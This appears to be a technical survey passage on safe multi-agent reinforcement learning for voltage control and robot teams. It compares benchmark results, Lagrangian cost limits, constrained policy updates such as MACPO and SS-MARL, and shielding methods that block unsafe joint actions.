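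Researchers differ on how serious a voltage breach is. Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, warn that large fluctuations can damage equipment irreversibly and bring down the system. Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, lists voltage among the quantities that can safely deviate on occasion. Wang and colleagues chose voltage control as a test problem partly because it has a relatively large tolerance and its failures are less severe than those in other parts of power-system control. These views are compatible if the seriousness of a breach depends on its size and duration. A few minutes at 1.06 are very different from a sustained 1.20, but a simple count of breaches does not distinguish between them.

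### The MAPDN benchmark

Wang and colleagues built the Multi-Agent Power Distribution Networks environment (MAPDN), which became a common test for MARL. It has three simulated networks, with 6, 22 and 38 inverters. Demand is based on three years of records from 232 electricity consumers in Portugal, and solar output on records from a Belgian network operator. The agents act every three minutes of simulated time. Each observes only its own region, and all share a reward that penalizes voltage deviations and, with a smaller weight, reactive power use.

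The table gives the share of time steps in which at least one bus was outside the permitted voltage range, calculated from the test results of Wang and colleagues. In droop control, each inverter follows a fixed rule that ties its reactive power to its own voltage. Optimal power flow is calculated centrally, using a full model of the network. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) trains each agent's policy with a central critic. The MADDPG and MAPPO agents in the table were trained with a penalty proportional to the voltage deviation.

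| Controller | 33 buses, 6 agents | 141 buses, 22 agents | 322 buses, 38 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 29.4% | 62.1% | 67.9% |
| Droop control | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Optimal power flow | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| MADDPG | 8.0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| MAPPO | 31.8% | 25.4% | 60.0% |

Even with the best of the seven learning algorithms in each case, breaches occurred in 3, 4 and 22 per cent of steps on the three networks. On the smallest network, MAPPO did slightly worse than no control. Most buses stayed within the range even during a breach. With MADDPG on the largest network, for example, about one bus in ten was outside it on average.

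The simple droop rule kept voltages within limits almost perfectly without any learning, so the case for learning has to rest on something else, such as lower energy losses. With this penalty, MADDPG lost less energy than droop control on the smallest network, about as much on the middle one and more on the largest. With other forms of the penalty, it lost less than droop control on the two larger networks, but with more breaches. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues tested the learned policies on only 10 runs and the conventional methods on 100, and because, as they note, droop control reacts much faster inside a real inverter than the three-minute steps suggest.

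All these figures describe finished policies. Wang and colleagues also plot results over the course of training, but these come from separate tests after every 20 training runs, so they leave out breaches during exploration. Such breaches were probably more common, because the exploration noise had a standard deviation of 1.0, while the permitted actions ranged only from −0.8 to 0.8, or from −0.6 to 0.6 on the middle network. Even after the algorithm limits the noisy action to this range, the noise can move an inverter across most of it.

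Wang and colleagues restricted the range of the agents' actions to prevent them from overloading the network, but their combined actions could still overload it. When this happens, the simulator returns to the last state, ends the run and gives the agents a reward of −200. A real network cannot return to its last state, so the overload would remain after the agents received the penalty.

MAPDN also leaves out most delayed effects. Demand and sunshine come from recorded data, and the simulator recalculates the voltages at every step, so an inverter's setting barely affects later steps. A method that works well on MAPDN may still have trouble with batteries, where delayed effects matter.

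### Newer results

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025) calls it a common choice, and *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the same three networks.

Trained policies have become better at staying within safety limits. Qu and colleagues trained agents with a separate penalty for voltage breaches and an adjustable weight on that penalty. The agents kept all buses within limits in nearly 100 per cent of steps on the two smaller networks and about 90 per cent on the largest. In the same experiments, MADDPG did so in about 92 and 90 per cent of steps on the smaller networks and about 75 per cent on the largest.

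The form of the cost made a large difference. With a cost of 1 for any breach and 0 otherwise, the agents learned to avoid breaches on the smallest network but not on the other two. They generally did better when the cost was reduced to 0.5 for breaches that left at least 90 per cent of the buses within limits. On a large network, almost every joint action of an untrained team breaches a limit somewhere, so a cost of 1 for every breach gives the agents little information about which actions are less bad.

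*Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) applies a similar penalty to electric-vehicle charging and reports about 45 per cent less voltage violation over 100 runs. It also adds a transformer, a type of neural network that helps the agents use past observations, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The percentage also doesn't show how much violation remained.

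Mylonas and colleagues correct actions before they take effect instead of penalizing breaches. Their agents control batteries and the electricity demand of buildings. A statistical model fitted to past measurements predicts the voltage at every bus from the agents' observations and proposed actions. If a predicted voltage is outside the limits, a safety layer makes the smallest change to the joint action that brings the predicted voltage back within them.

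The agents don't need to know the network's layout or the properties of its lines. But somebody has to collect voltage measurements from the whole network before the safety layer can work, and the layer can only prevent breaches that its model predicts. The model is linear in the agents' actions, while real voltages are not, so its errors may grow when agents try unusual combinations of actions.

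*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers some of what MAPDN leaves out. It places four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads on a 141-bus network, with one agent for each device. Batteries and loads that can defer their demand add delayed effects. The shared reward covers only energy losses, while three separate costs record voltage breaches, overheated lines and commands that a device can't carry out. Researchers can therefore see which limit the agents broke rather than infer it from a low reward.

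### Harm on real equipment

Some of these dangers are well documented on real networks. Engineers have studied the voltage rise caused by local generation for more than two decades. On 28 April 2025, power failed across Spain and Portugal after rising voltages led generators to disconnect, which raised voltages further in a cascade. Learning controllers were not involved, but the blackout shows that a voltage problem can spread through a real power system.

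For learning agents, Wang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues counted breaches only in simulated networks. Jin warns that unsafe learning could cause equipment damage and life-threatening blackouts, and Kushwaha and colleagues warn that it could damage robots, but these are possible harms rather than recorded ones. A simulated voltage of 1.07 shows that the agents crossed a limit, but not whether a device would have failed or how many others would have disconnected. MAPDN calculates the steady state of the network at each step and leaves every inverter connected, so it cannot reproduce a cascade. Its breach rates could therefore overstate or understate the damage that the same agents would do on a real network.

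## Limiting expected harm while agents learn

Of the four approaches, limiting expected cost requires the least knowledge of the physical system. It needs no model of how the power network or the robots respond to an action, only a cost signal. The signal can be any quantity measured after each step, such as minutes outside the voltage band, collisions between robots or degrees above a cable's rated temperature. The algorithm learns to predict future cost in the same way as future reward, so the approach works with large neural networks and complicated observations.

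Gu and colleagues point out that alternatives from control theory, such as barrier certificates, often depend on specific assumptions about the system's states and dynamics. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that multi-agent problems can be too large for the model-based methods that work with one agent, and that meeting a limit at every moment can be too difficult or too conservative in a system with random disturbances. A learned estimate of cost can also cover a longer period than a check on the next step, which helps with delayed harm such as a battery that is empty by the evening peak.

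The agents still learn which actions are harmful by taking them, and how much harm they do depends on how the algorithm updates their policies to meet a limit on expected harm.

### From a fixed penalty to an adjustable price

Any MARL algorithm can use a fixed penalty. The agents train on $r-wc$, and the designer has to guess the weight $w$. Suppose a team of delivery robots is allowed an average of at most one collision per run and could learn one of three joint policies.

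| Joint policy | Return | Collisions per run | Score with weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 5 | $100-5w$ |
| Careful | 90 | 1 | $90-w$ |
| Very slow | 60 | 0 | $60$ |

The careful policy is the best one within the limit, but it has the highest score only if $w$ is between 2.5 and 30. With a smaller weight the robots learn to drive fast and collide, and with a larger one they learn to crawl. To calculate this range, an engineer would need to know the returns and collisions of policies that nobody has trained yet, and the range changes with the task. If the careful policy had a return of 65 instead of 90, no weight would give it the highest score of the three. This is an example of the duality gap, which also matters when agents divide a limit among themselves.

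Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, tested algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach their goals without colliding. For the algorithms that used a fixed penalty, they set the collision penalty to half the reward for reaching a goal. They report that a larger penalty did not make the robots safer and stopped the rewards from converging.

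A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the fixed weight with a price that the algorithm adjusts. The agents train on $r-\lambda c$. After each round, the algorithm measures the average cost $J_c$ of the current policy, compares it with the limit $d$, and updates the price with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

With a limit of 1, a measured cost of 5 and $\alpha=0.1$, the Lagrange multiplier rises by $0.1\times(5-1)=0.4$. It rises after the agents have exceeded the limit, because the algorithm measures the cost from the runs with five collisions.

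A single increase in $\lambda$ may also be too small to change what the agents do. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the robots always learn the policy with the highest score, they keep driving fast until $\lambda$ passes 2.5, which takes seven rounds. They then switch to the careful policy, whose cost equals the limit, so $\lambda$ stays at 2.8. Unless $\lambda$ is clipped at zero, it equals its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the total excess cost so far. To raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 2.5 at this step size, the team therefore has to accumulate an excess cost of 25, whether over a few rounds or many.

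A larger step size reduces this excess but can overshoot. With $\alpha=10$, a single round raises the Lagrange multiplier to 40, and the robots learn to move very slowly. A higher starting multiplier can prevent early breaches, but choosing it takes the same guesswork as choosing a fixed weight. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same update but caps the multiplier.

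The advantage of the multiplier is that if learning settles, it settles on a policy that meets the limit, because the multiplier stops changing only if the cost equals the limit, or if the cost is below the limit and the multiplier is already zero. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) notes that the problem is generally non-convex, so algorithms can at best be expected to converge to a first-order stationary point, where no small change to the policies gives a first-order improvement. The final policy may therefore be a poor one, since a team can get stuck at such a point even if a much better joint policy exists.

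### How a changing price distorts value estimates

Adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ causes another problem, because it changes the agents' training reward. Suppose the team can expect a reward of 10 and a cost of 5 from some state. With $\lambda=0.4$ the state is worth $10-0.4\times5=8$, and with $\lambda=0.8$ it is worth 6. After $\lambda$ rises to 0.8, a critic trained at 0.4 still predicts 8. When the results turn out worse than predicted, the algorithm makes the agents' recent actions less likely, even if those actions were no worse than usual.

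Tabas and colleagues avoid this by training two critics, one for reward and one for cost, and combining their estimates at the current price:

$$V(s,\lambda)=V_r(s)-\lambda V_c(s)$$

In the example, the critics learn 10 and 5, and these values remain correct when the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ changes. For a single cost, Tabas and colleagues prove that separate critics can reduce the mean squared prediction error by up to $\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]$. The benefit is largest when $\lambda$ varies widely and costs are high, as is likely early in training.

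They tested this with two simulated agents that each tried to reach a landmark. The landmarks lay outside the jointly safe region, so the agents could not both reach them without breaking the constraint. Over five training runs, separate critics led to safer policies throughout training. The size of the effect may differ in a large cooperative team, because the test used only two agents, with individual goals instead of a shared reward. But the error comes from the changing penalty weight, which a shared reward does not remove.

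Tabas and colleagues also show that the multiplier limits how often breaches occur if each breach has a cost of 1, and can limit their severity if the cost grows with the size of the breach.

### MACPO, step by step

Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), one of two algorithms by Gu and colleagues, checks the limit before each update instead of increasing a penalty afterwards. It extends constrained policy optimisation, a single-agent method by Achiam and colleagues (2017), and updates the agents one at a time, as HATRPO does.

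Before an update, the algorithm has data only from the old joint policy $\pi$. It uses them to predict how a new joint policy $\bar\pi$ would perform. The predictions are called surrogates. The surrogate reward is the average advantage that HATRPO also uses. The surrogate cost averages the cost advantage of the agent's own new actions over the states that the old policy visited:

$$L_c^i(\bar\pi_i)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a_i\sim\bar\pi_i}\big[A_c^i(s,a_i)\big]$$

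Here $A_c^i(s,a_i)$ is the extra cost to agent $i$ of taking action $a_i$ in state $s$ instead of following its old policy. A surrogate of $-0.2$ predicts that the agent's cost will fall by 0.2.

Like HATRPO's estimates, these predictions leave out the fact that new policies lead to different states. Gu and colleagues therefore prove a bound on how far a cost can rise when all the agents change their policies:

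$$J_c^i(\bar\pi)\le J_c^i(\pi)+L_c^i(\bar\pi_i)+\nu_c^i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_h,\bar\pi_h),\qquad \nu_c^i=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_c^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first term on the right is agent $i$'s current cost, and the second is the predicted change in that cost from its own new actions. The third is a safety margin that grows with the size of every agent's policy change, not just agent $i$'s. The prediction is more reliable when these changes are smaller.

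The theoretical version of MACPO uses this bound as follows:

1. Compute the exact reward and cost advantages for every state and action under the current joint policy.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. For the next agent in the order, calculate how far its policy may move without pushing any other agent's cost bound over its limit.
4. Among the policies within that distance, keep those whose own cost bound stays within the agent's limit, after subtracting the margin that earlier agents have used.
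5. From these, choose the policy with the highest surrogate reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy.
6. When every agent has had its turn, run the new joint policy and start again.

Gu and colleagues prove that if the agents follow this procedure, every joint policy in the sequence meets all the cost limits, and the expected return never falls from one round to the next.

The cost part of the theorem follows from steps 3 and 4, because each agent leaves enough slack for all the bounds to hold. The reward part follows as it does for HATRPO, because each agent can always keep its old policy.

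The guarantee holds during learning because the agents explore by sampling actions from the randomised policies that the theorem covers, so the expected harm already includes harm from exploration. Methods that start with a Lagrange multiplier of zero have no comparable guarantee.

### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem requires the first joint policy to satisfy the limits. The allowed distance in step 3 depends on the slack, the difference between each agent's limit and its current cost. If an agent is over its limit, its slack is negative and the calculation no longer works. Gu and colleagues nevertheless allow unsafe starting policies in their description of the algorithm and started their experiments from such policies, so the theorem cannot cover those runs from the beginning.

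The theorem also assumes exact advantages for every state and action, but a real team has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. The estimates are probably worst in rare and dangerous situations, where the agents have little data.

The third condition is that the policy changes are small, and the bound allows only extremely small ones. Suppose the limit is 1, each agent's current cost is 0.6, and the largest cost advantage is 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\nu_c^i$ is again 39,600. If the surrogate predicts no change in cost, the policy changes of all agents can add up to at most $0.4/39{,}600$, or about 0.00001, so each agent's share shrinks as the team grows.

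An agent with no slack can stop the rest of the team from learning. If one robot's cost is exactly at its limit, step 3 sets every other robot's allowed distance to zero, since any change to their policies might raise that cost. The robot at the limit can still change its own policy if the others have slack, but if two robots are at their limits, no robot can change its policy. When the limit is zero, a feasible team has no slack. The theorem still holds, because a team that never changes its policy never breaks a limit or loses reward.

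Even if every condition holds, the guarantee still covers only expected cost.

### What the working algorithm gives up

Like HATRPO, MACPO relies on approximations in practice. The working version limits the average difference between the old and new policies instead of the largest one, and replaces the reward and cost surrogates with linear approximations. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the problem that each agent then solves. In slightly different letters, it is

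$$\max_{\Delta}\;g^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+b^{\top}\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters of the agent's network. The vectors $g$ and $b$ show how the reward and cost change with each parameter, and $e$ is the current cost minus the limit. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy, and $\delta$ is the largest alteration allowed. The algorithm solves this problem and then shrinks the step until the sampled data show a higher surrogate reward and no predicted breach.

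If the current cost is 5 and the limit is 1, then $e=4$, and the agent would need to lower its cost by 4 in one step. A small step can rarely do that. When it can't, the agent takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and moves in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. From an unsafe start, the team may need many recovery steps, during which it keeps breaching the limit.

The working version also drops the safety margin from the cost constraint. In the MuJoCo experiments described below, Gu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0065. If the largest cost advantage is 1, a policy change of that size would require a margin of at least 257 for each agent. But a cost of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of only 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, so at these step sizes the bound doesn't rule out any possible total cost.

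Without the margin, the agents can miss dangers that arise from their joint actions. In the earlier example of two cars at a junction, both currently wait. The second car's surrogate reward takes the first car's update into account, but its surrogate cost is computed as if the first car still followed its old policy and waited. If each car raises its probability of entering from 0 to 0.1, both therefore predict no increase in cost, while the true probability of a crash rises to 0.01. In the theoretical algorithm, the margin covers this error. In the working version, the agents correct it only in later rounds, after crashes have appeared in the data.

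Small steps keep the error small because the probability of a crash grows with the product of the two cars' changes. If both cars change their probabilities by a tenth as much, the error is a hundred times smaller. There is therefore still a reason to use small steps in the working algorithm, but no proof that its particular step size is safe.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian

The second algorithm by Gu and colleagues, MAPPO-Lagrangian, also updates agents sequentially but enforces the limits with Lagrange multipliers. Each agent trains on its reward advantage minus its weighted cost advantage, $A^i-\lambda_i A_c^i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the agent's own multiplier. MAPPO's clipping rule keeps the new policy close to the old one.

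MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids calculations with the matrix $H$, whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters, and is therefore easier to implement. But the agent optimises reward and cost together, so a large enough reward can outweigh the cost until the multiplier has increased enough. MACPO instead requires each update to keep the predicted cost within the limit. Zhao and colleagues say it is unknown whether MAPPO-Lagrangian has any worst-case guarantee on its costs.

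They also found that its performance depended heavily on the multiplier's coefficient. They used 0.38 for one type of simulated robot, 0.46 for another, and between 0.14 and 0.68 for two tasks with robot hands. For the hands, they updated the multiplier at rates of 0.0000001 and 0.0000009. At the lower rate, an excess cost of 100 that lasted for 1,000 updates would raise the multiplier by only about 0.01. The multiplier therefore probably acted much like a fixed penalty in these tests, and the researchers again had to find a suitable weight for each task.

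### Tests on simulated robots

Gu and colleagues built two benchmarks to test both algorithms. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo uses the MuJoCo physics simulator and divides the joints of one robot among several agents. In the "2x4 Ant" task, for example, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot. The Ant robots must move along a corridor, and they incur a cost of 1 for each step in which they are less than 1.8 metres from a wall or have fallen over. In the HalfCheetah tasks, a two-legged robot must keep its distance from moving obstacles.

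Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite uses robot arms. In the task for which Gu and colleagues report results, two arms have to fit a peg into a hole without touching a forbidden area. The benchmark can assign one agent to each arm or one to each of the 14 joints.

Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three algorithms without safety constraints: MAPPO, a version of it with a separate critic for each agent (IPPO), and HAPPO, which combines HATRPO's sequential updates with clipping. They ran each algorithm five times and plotted its reward and cost during training. By the end, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian had costs close to zero and met their limits on all the tasks, while the other three largely exceeded the limits.

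The safety constraints reduced reward in some cases. HAPPO earned at least as much reward as the constrained algorithms on every task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, and on the difficult Ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO, which was unconstrained.

Both constrained algorithms started with policies that broke the safety limits, then learned to meet them, quickly according to Gu and colleagues. MACPO's cost fell steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian took only five optimisation steps per round, so it sometimes failed to solve the constrained problem in the early rounds, but it soon stabilised. Each round used a batch of 16,000 steps, or 16 full 1,000-step runs in the MuJoCo tasks, so even a few unsafe rounds involve a lot of unsafe behaviour. Gu and colleagues do not add up the breaches that occurred before the agents met the limits.

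None of the three baselines received any information about cost, so the experiments show that a cost constraint is better than no protection, but not whether it is better than a well-chosen fixed penalty. In the MuJoCo tasks, all the agents control parts of a single body and incur costs together, whereas devices spread across a power network would have separate costs and less information about each other.

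Zhao and colleagues later repeated many of the MuJoCo tasks with much looser limits, set at half the cost that unconstrained algorithms incurred after a million steps. For the Ant tasks they list a limit of 50, compared with 0.2 in the settings of Gu and colleagues. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian again met the limits. In the tasks with robot hands, however, MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer to become safe. In one of them, its cost then dropped suddenly and its reward fell sharply.

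### Faster updates and larger teams

MACPO slows down as the team grows because each agent has to solve its own constrained problem in turn. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it processed 218 steps per second when two agents controlled the Ant robot and 73 when eight did.

Their own algorithm, MAFOCOPS, first works out the ideal new policy without regard to whether a neural network can represent it:

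$$\pi_i^*(a_i\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A^i(s,a_i)-\lambda A_c^i(s,a_i)}{\tau}\Big)$$

Actions with a high reward advantage become more likely, and actions with a high cost advantage become less likely. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the policy changes. The algorithm then trains the agent's network to approximate this ideal policy. It needs only first derivatives, so it does not use the matrix $H$.

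MAFOCOPS ran 9 to 58 per cent faster than MACPO, and more than 50 per cent faster in every task with eight agents. It also earned more reward overall while meeting the limits. Its approximate guarantee still weakens as the team grows, because the amount by which it may exceed the limits is a sum over all the agents' policy changes.

SS-MARL, an algorithm by Du and colleagues, addresses a different problem of scale. An ordinary policy network has a fixed number of inputs, so a policy trained for three robots cannot control thirty. SS-MARL uses a graph neural network, in which each robot combines information about nearby obstacles with messages from nearby robots. The network can handle any number of neighbours, and all the robots can use the same one.

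SS-MARL updates its policies much as MACPO does, but it can recover when an agent breaks several limits at once. The recovery step gives more weight to costs that exceed their limits by more, and none to costs within their limits. For example, if one cost is 2 above its limit and another is 1 above, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27.

Du and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots that had to reach their goals among obstacles. MACPO and SS-MARL had a limit of one collision per robot per run of 100 steps. MAPPO and InforMARL, which also uses a graph network, had the fixed penalty instead. The table shows collisions per robot in 100 test runs after training, calculated from the reported costs, assuming these are team totals. The share of runs in which all robots reached their goals is in brackets.

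| Algorithm | Protection | 3 robots | 6 robots | 9 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL, shared policy | Limit | 0.69 (100%) | 0.69 (93%) | 0.78 (3%) |
| SS-MARL, separate policies | Limit | 1.30 (100%) | 1.08 (38%) | 0.94 (0%) |
| InforMARL | Fixed penalty | 1.31 (98%) | 1.94 (52%) | 1.56 (0%) |
| MACPO, shared policy | Limit | 2.57 (87%) | 3.92 (0%) | 4.24 (0%) |
| MACPO, separate policies | Limit | 2.68 (10%) | 4.16 (0%) | 2.23 (0%) |
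| MAPPO | Fixed penalty | 3.47 (96%) | 2.31 (6%) | 4.23 (0%) |

MACPO exceeded its limit by a factor of two to four in every case, although it had access to information about the whole system. InforMARL, which used a fixed penalty, had fewer collisions than MACPO, which used an explicit limit. The form of the safety constraint alone therefore cannot explain the results, and the design of the network seems to matter at least as much. SS-MARL and InforMARL are the most similar pair, since both use graph networks and local information. With a shared policy, SS-MARL had at most about half as many collisions as InforMARL, which supports the use of a limit, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

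Costs during training followed a similar pattern to those in the MuJoCo experiments. In a smaller test with two robots, the average cost gradually converged to around the limit, so the limit did not hold from the start. In two other tasks, where robots had to form a circle or a line, costs mostly stayed within the limit, and recovery steps corrected the slight excesses. A stricter limit led the robots to take longer, safer routes, and their rewards rose more slowly.

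Training a small team and then enlarging it worked better than training a large one. Du and colleagues used a policy trained with three robots to control teams of up to 96, without further training, in runs of 200 steps. With 96 robots, more than 90 per cent of runs succeeded, and each robot had fewer than five collisions on average. The limit during training was equivalent to two collisions in 200 steps, so the larger teams may have exceeded it. The method does not guarantee that a policy that meets the limit with three robots will also meet it with 96.

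Du and colleagues also ran policies already trained in simulation on teams of three and six small wheeled vehicles, and none of the vehicles collided. The vehicles did no exploring of their own, and conditions were favourable because a motion-capture system supplied their positions.

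## Blocking unsafe joint actions before they happen

A single joint action can break equipment, and a limit on expected cost makes that action less likely only after the harm has appeared in the data. Shielding instead puts a filter between the agents and the physical system. The filter checks each proposed joint action and changes it if it is unsafe.

A filter that blocks unsafe joint actions is most useful at the start of training, when policies act almost at random and an algorithm that learns from harm has learned nothing yet. The filter works from the first step. If it can check every joint action, it also protects a large team as well as a small one, because it blocks every dangerous combination, even though twenty exploring agents may propose them far more often than two.

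A filter can also block unsafe joint actions while allowing safe ones that separate policies would have to rule out. Two cars that choose independently at a junction can rule out a crash only if one always gives way. A filter that receives both choices has to intervene only when both cars would enter, so either car can still go first.

Engineers can block unsafe joint actions in advance only if they know enough about the system to predict which ones are dangerous. The simplest filter is an action mask, a fixed rule that removes forbidden options, such as abrupt changes to a motorway's speed limit, before an agent chooses. Other filters calculate whether an action that looks harmless now will lead to a safety violation later.

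### How a shield works

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields from single-agent learning to teams. Engineers build the shield before training starts:

1. They write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The formula $\square\neg\text{collision}$, for example, means that a collision never happens.
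2. They supply a coarse model of the system, which covers only what matters for the rule.
3. A program combines the rule and the model into a game between two players. One player chooses what the environment does, within what the model allows, and the other chooses the agents' joint action. The second player loses if the rule is ever broken.
4. The program solves the game and stores which joint actions are safe in each state.

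To solve the game, the program can start with the set of all states that satisfy the rule and remove those in which no joint action is certain to lead to a state still in the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining states form the winning region. From each of them, at least one joint action keeps the system in the region whatever the environment does.

A car that travels at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. At 20 metres from the obstacle, it has not broken any rule, but it can no longer avoid the collision, so the program removes that state. The shield therefore has to make the car brake earlier.

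During training, the shield allows every joint action that keeps the system in the winning region. It replaces any other joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. In an example from ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, two robots stand next to each other in a row of six cells. The left robot proposes to stay and the right one proposes to move left, so the shield changes only the right robot's action, making it stay. The right robot also receives a penalty of 1, which helps it learn to avoid such proposals.

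The coarse model can be much simpler than a model for planning. For two robots in a row of cells, it only has to track the distance between them. For a rescue team, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest a map based on low-resolution satellite images. Such a map may show the areas robots must avoid but not the fastest route, so the agents still have to learn that.

The shield guarantees that the constraint holds at every step, whatever learning algorithm the agents use, because it acts only on their outputs. This guarantee requires the system to start in the winning region and the model to include everything that could happen. If the model omits a danger, the shield may allow a harmful action.

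### From one central shield to several local ones

A central shield has to cover every combination of the agents' states and actions. On a grid with 36 cells, two agents have $36^2=1{,}296$ joint positions and four have $36^4$, or about 1.7 million. With five actions each, the number of joint actions grows from 25 to 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

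They therefore also developed factored shields, each covering one part of the map and whichever agents are in it. If the 36 cells form a square, four shields can each cover a three-by-three block. A shield that handles at most two robots has to distinguish only about $10^2=100$ joint positions, because each robot is either in one of the nine cells or outside the block.

An agent that crosses the border between two blocks affects two shields at once. Suppose the row of six cells has one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6, and a robot in cell 4 tries to move to cell 3. The second shield treats this as a request to leave, and the first as a request to join. If another robot is going to stay in cell 3, the first shield rejects the request. The robot then has to take the default action, which is to stay in cell 4, even if the second shield has approved its departure.

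The second shield also has to allow for the first shield blocking the first robot from leaving cell 4. If it let a third robot into the cell because the first was about to leave, the two would collide if the first was then blocked. It therefore keeps the third robot out until cell 4 is empty. This is safe but can delay the robots at every border.

The savings depend on how many agents can meet in one place. If all four robots may enter the same block, its shield must distinguish about $10^4$ joint positions instead of 100. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) makes the same criticism and adds that existing multi-agent shields are either not fully safe or need communication while the agents operate. Traffic junctions and narrow warehouse aisles are hard cases for factored shields because agents gather there.

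### What the shielding experiments found

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested two agents on four simulated grid maps. Each agent had to reach its own target and received a reward of 100 for arriving, −1 for each valid move and −30 for colliding with the other agent. The agents used CQ-learning, in which each agent acts independently except in situations where it has detected a conflict with others. The table shows averages from tests after 1,000 training runs. Agents with either kind of shield had no collisions in these tests.

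| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

The central shield increased the reward on three of the four maps. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. Factored shields led to lower rewards than the central shield on every map, and slightly lower rewards than no shield on two maps, probably because of delays at the borders.

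The same researchers also tried to prevent collisions by raising the penalty for them. With independent Q-learning, this did not eliminate collisions, and on two maps the agents learned to give up on reaching their targets. With CQ-learning, a fairly low penalty was enough to reduce collisions quickly, but some remained.

The evidence on safety during learning comes from a second experiment, since these tests evaluated finished policies. Four simulated agents trained with MADDPG for 20,000 runs on each of two navigation tasks. Without shields, they collided about 207 times in the first task and 14,419 times in the second. They never collided with factored shields. Rewards in the first task were similar with and without shields. In the second, agents without shields earned more but averaged 0.7 collisions per run.

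The zeros confirm that the shields worked as designed in an environment that matched their model. They don't show how well a coarse model would match a real system. The experiments also used at most four agents, each with its own target and reward, so they provide little evidence about large teams with a shared reward.

### Compositional shields

Brorholt and colleagues give each agent its own shield, which uses only that agent's observations. Designers decide in advance what each shield must guarantee and which of the other shields' guarantees it may rely on, instead of having the shields exchange messages during operation.

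Their main example is a line of ten simulated cars. The front car drives partly at random, and a separate agent controls each of the other nine. Once a second, each agent chooses to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

A car in the middle of the line cannot have a shield that controls only the gap in front, because the car behind might run into the middle car. In the model, this collision stops both cars, and the middle car can no longer control the gap in front.

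Ordering the guarantees solves this problem. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without any assumptions, that it will never hit the car in front. The next car's shield can rely on that guarantee and provide the same one for the car ahead of it, and so on up the line. Each shield relies only on guarantees that come earlier in the order. Without such an order, two shields could each rely on the other to prevent a crash, and neither would prevent it.

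This greatly reduces the computation. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they made the problem smaller by lowering the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine controlled cars.

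The second example is a simulated chemical plant with ten production units. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply consumers must never run empty. Each agent observes only a clock and the volume in its own tank. One outside supplier cannot always meet the demand on a consumer-facing unit, so that unit's shield has to rely on the units that feed it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required that no tank run empty, not just the two that supply consumers. They then computed the shields in less than a second.

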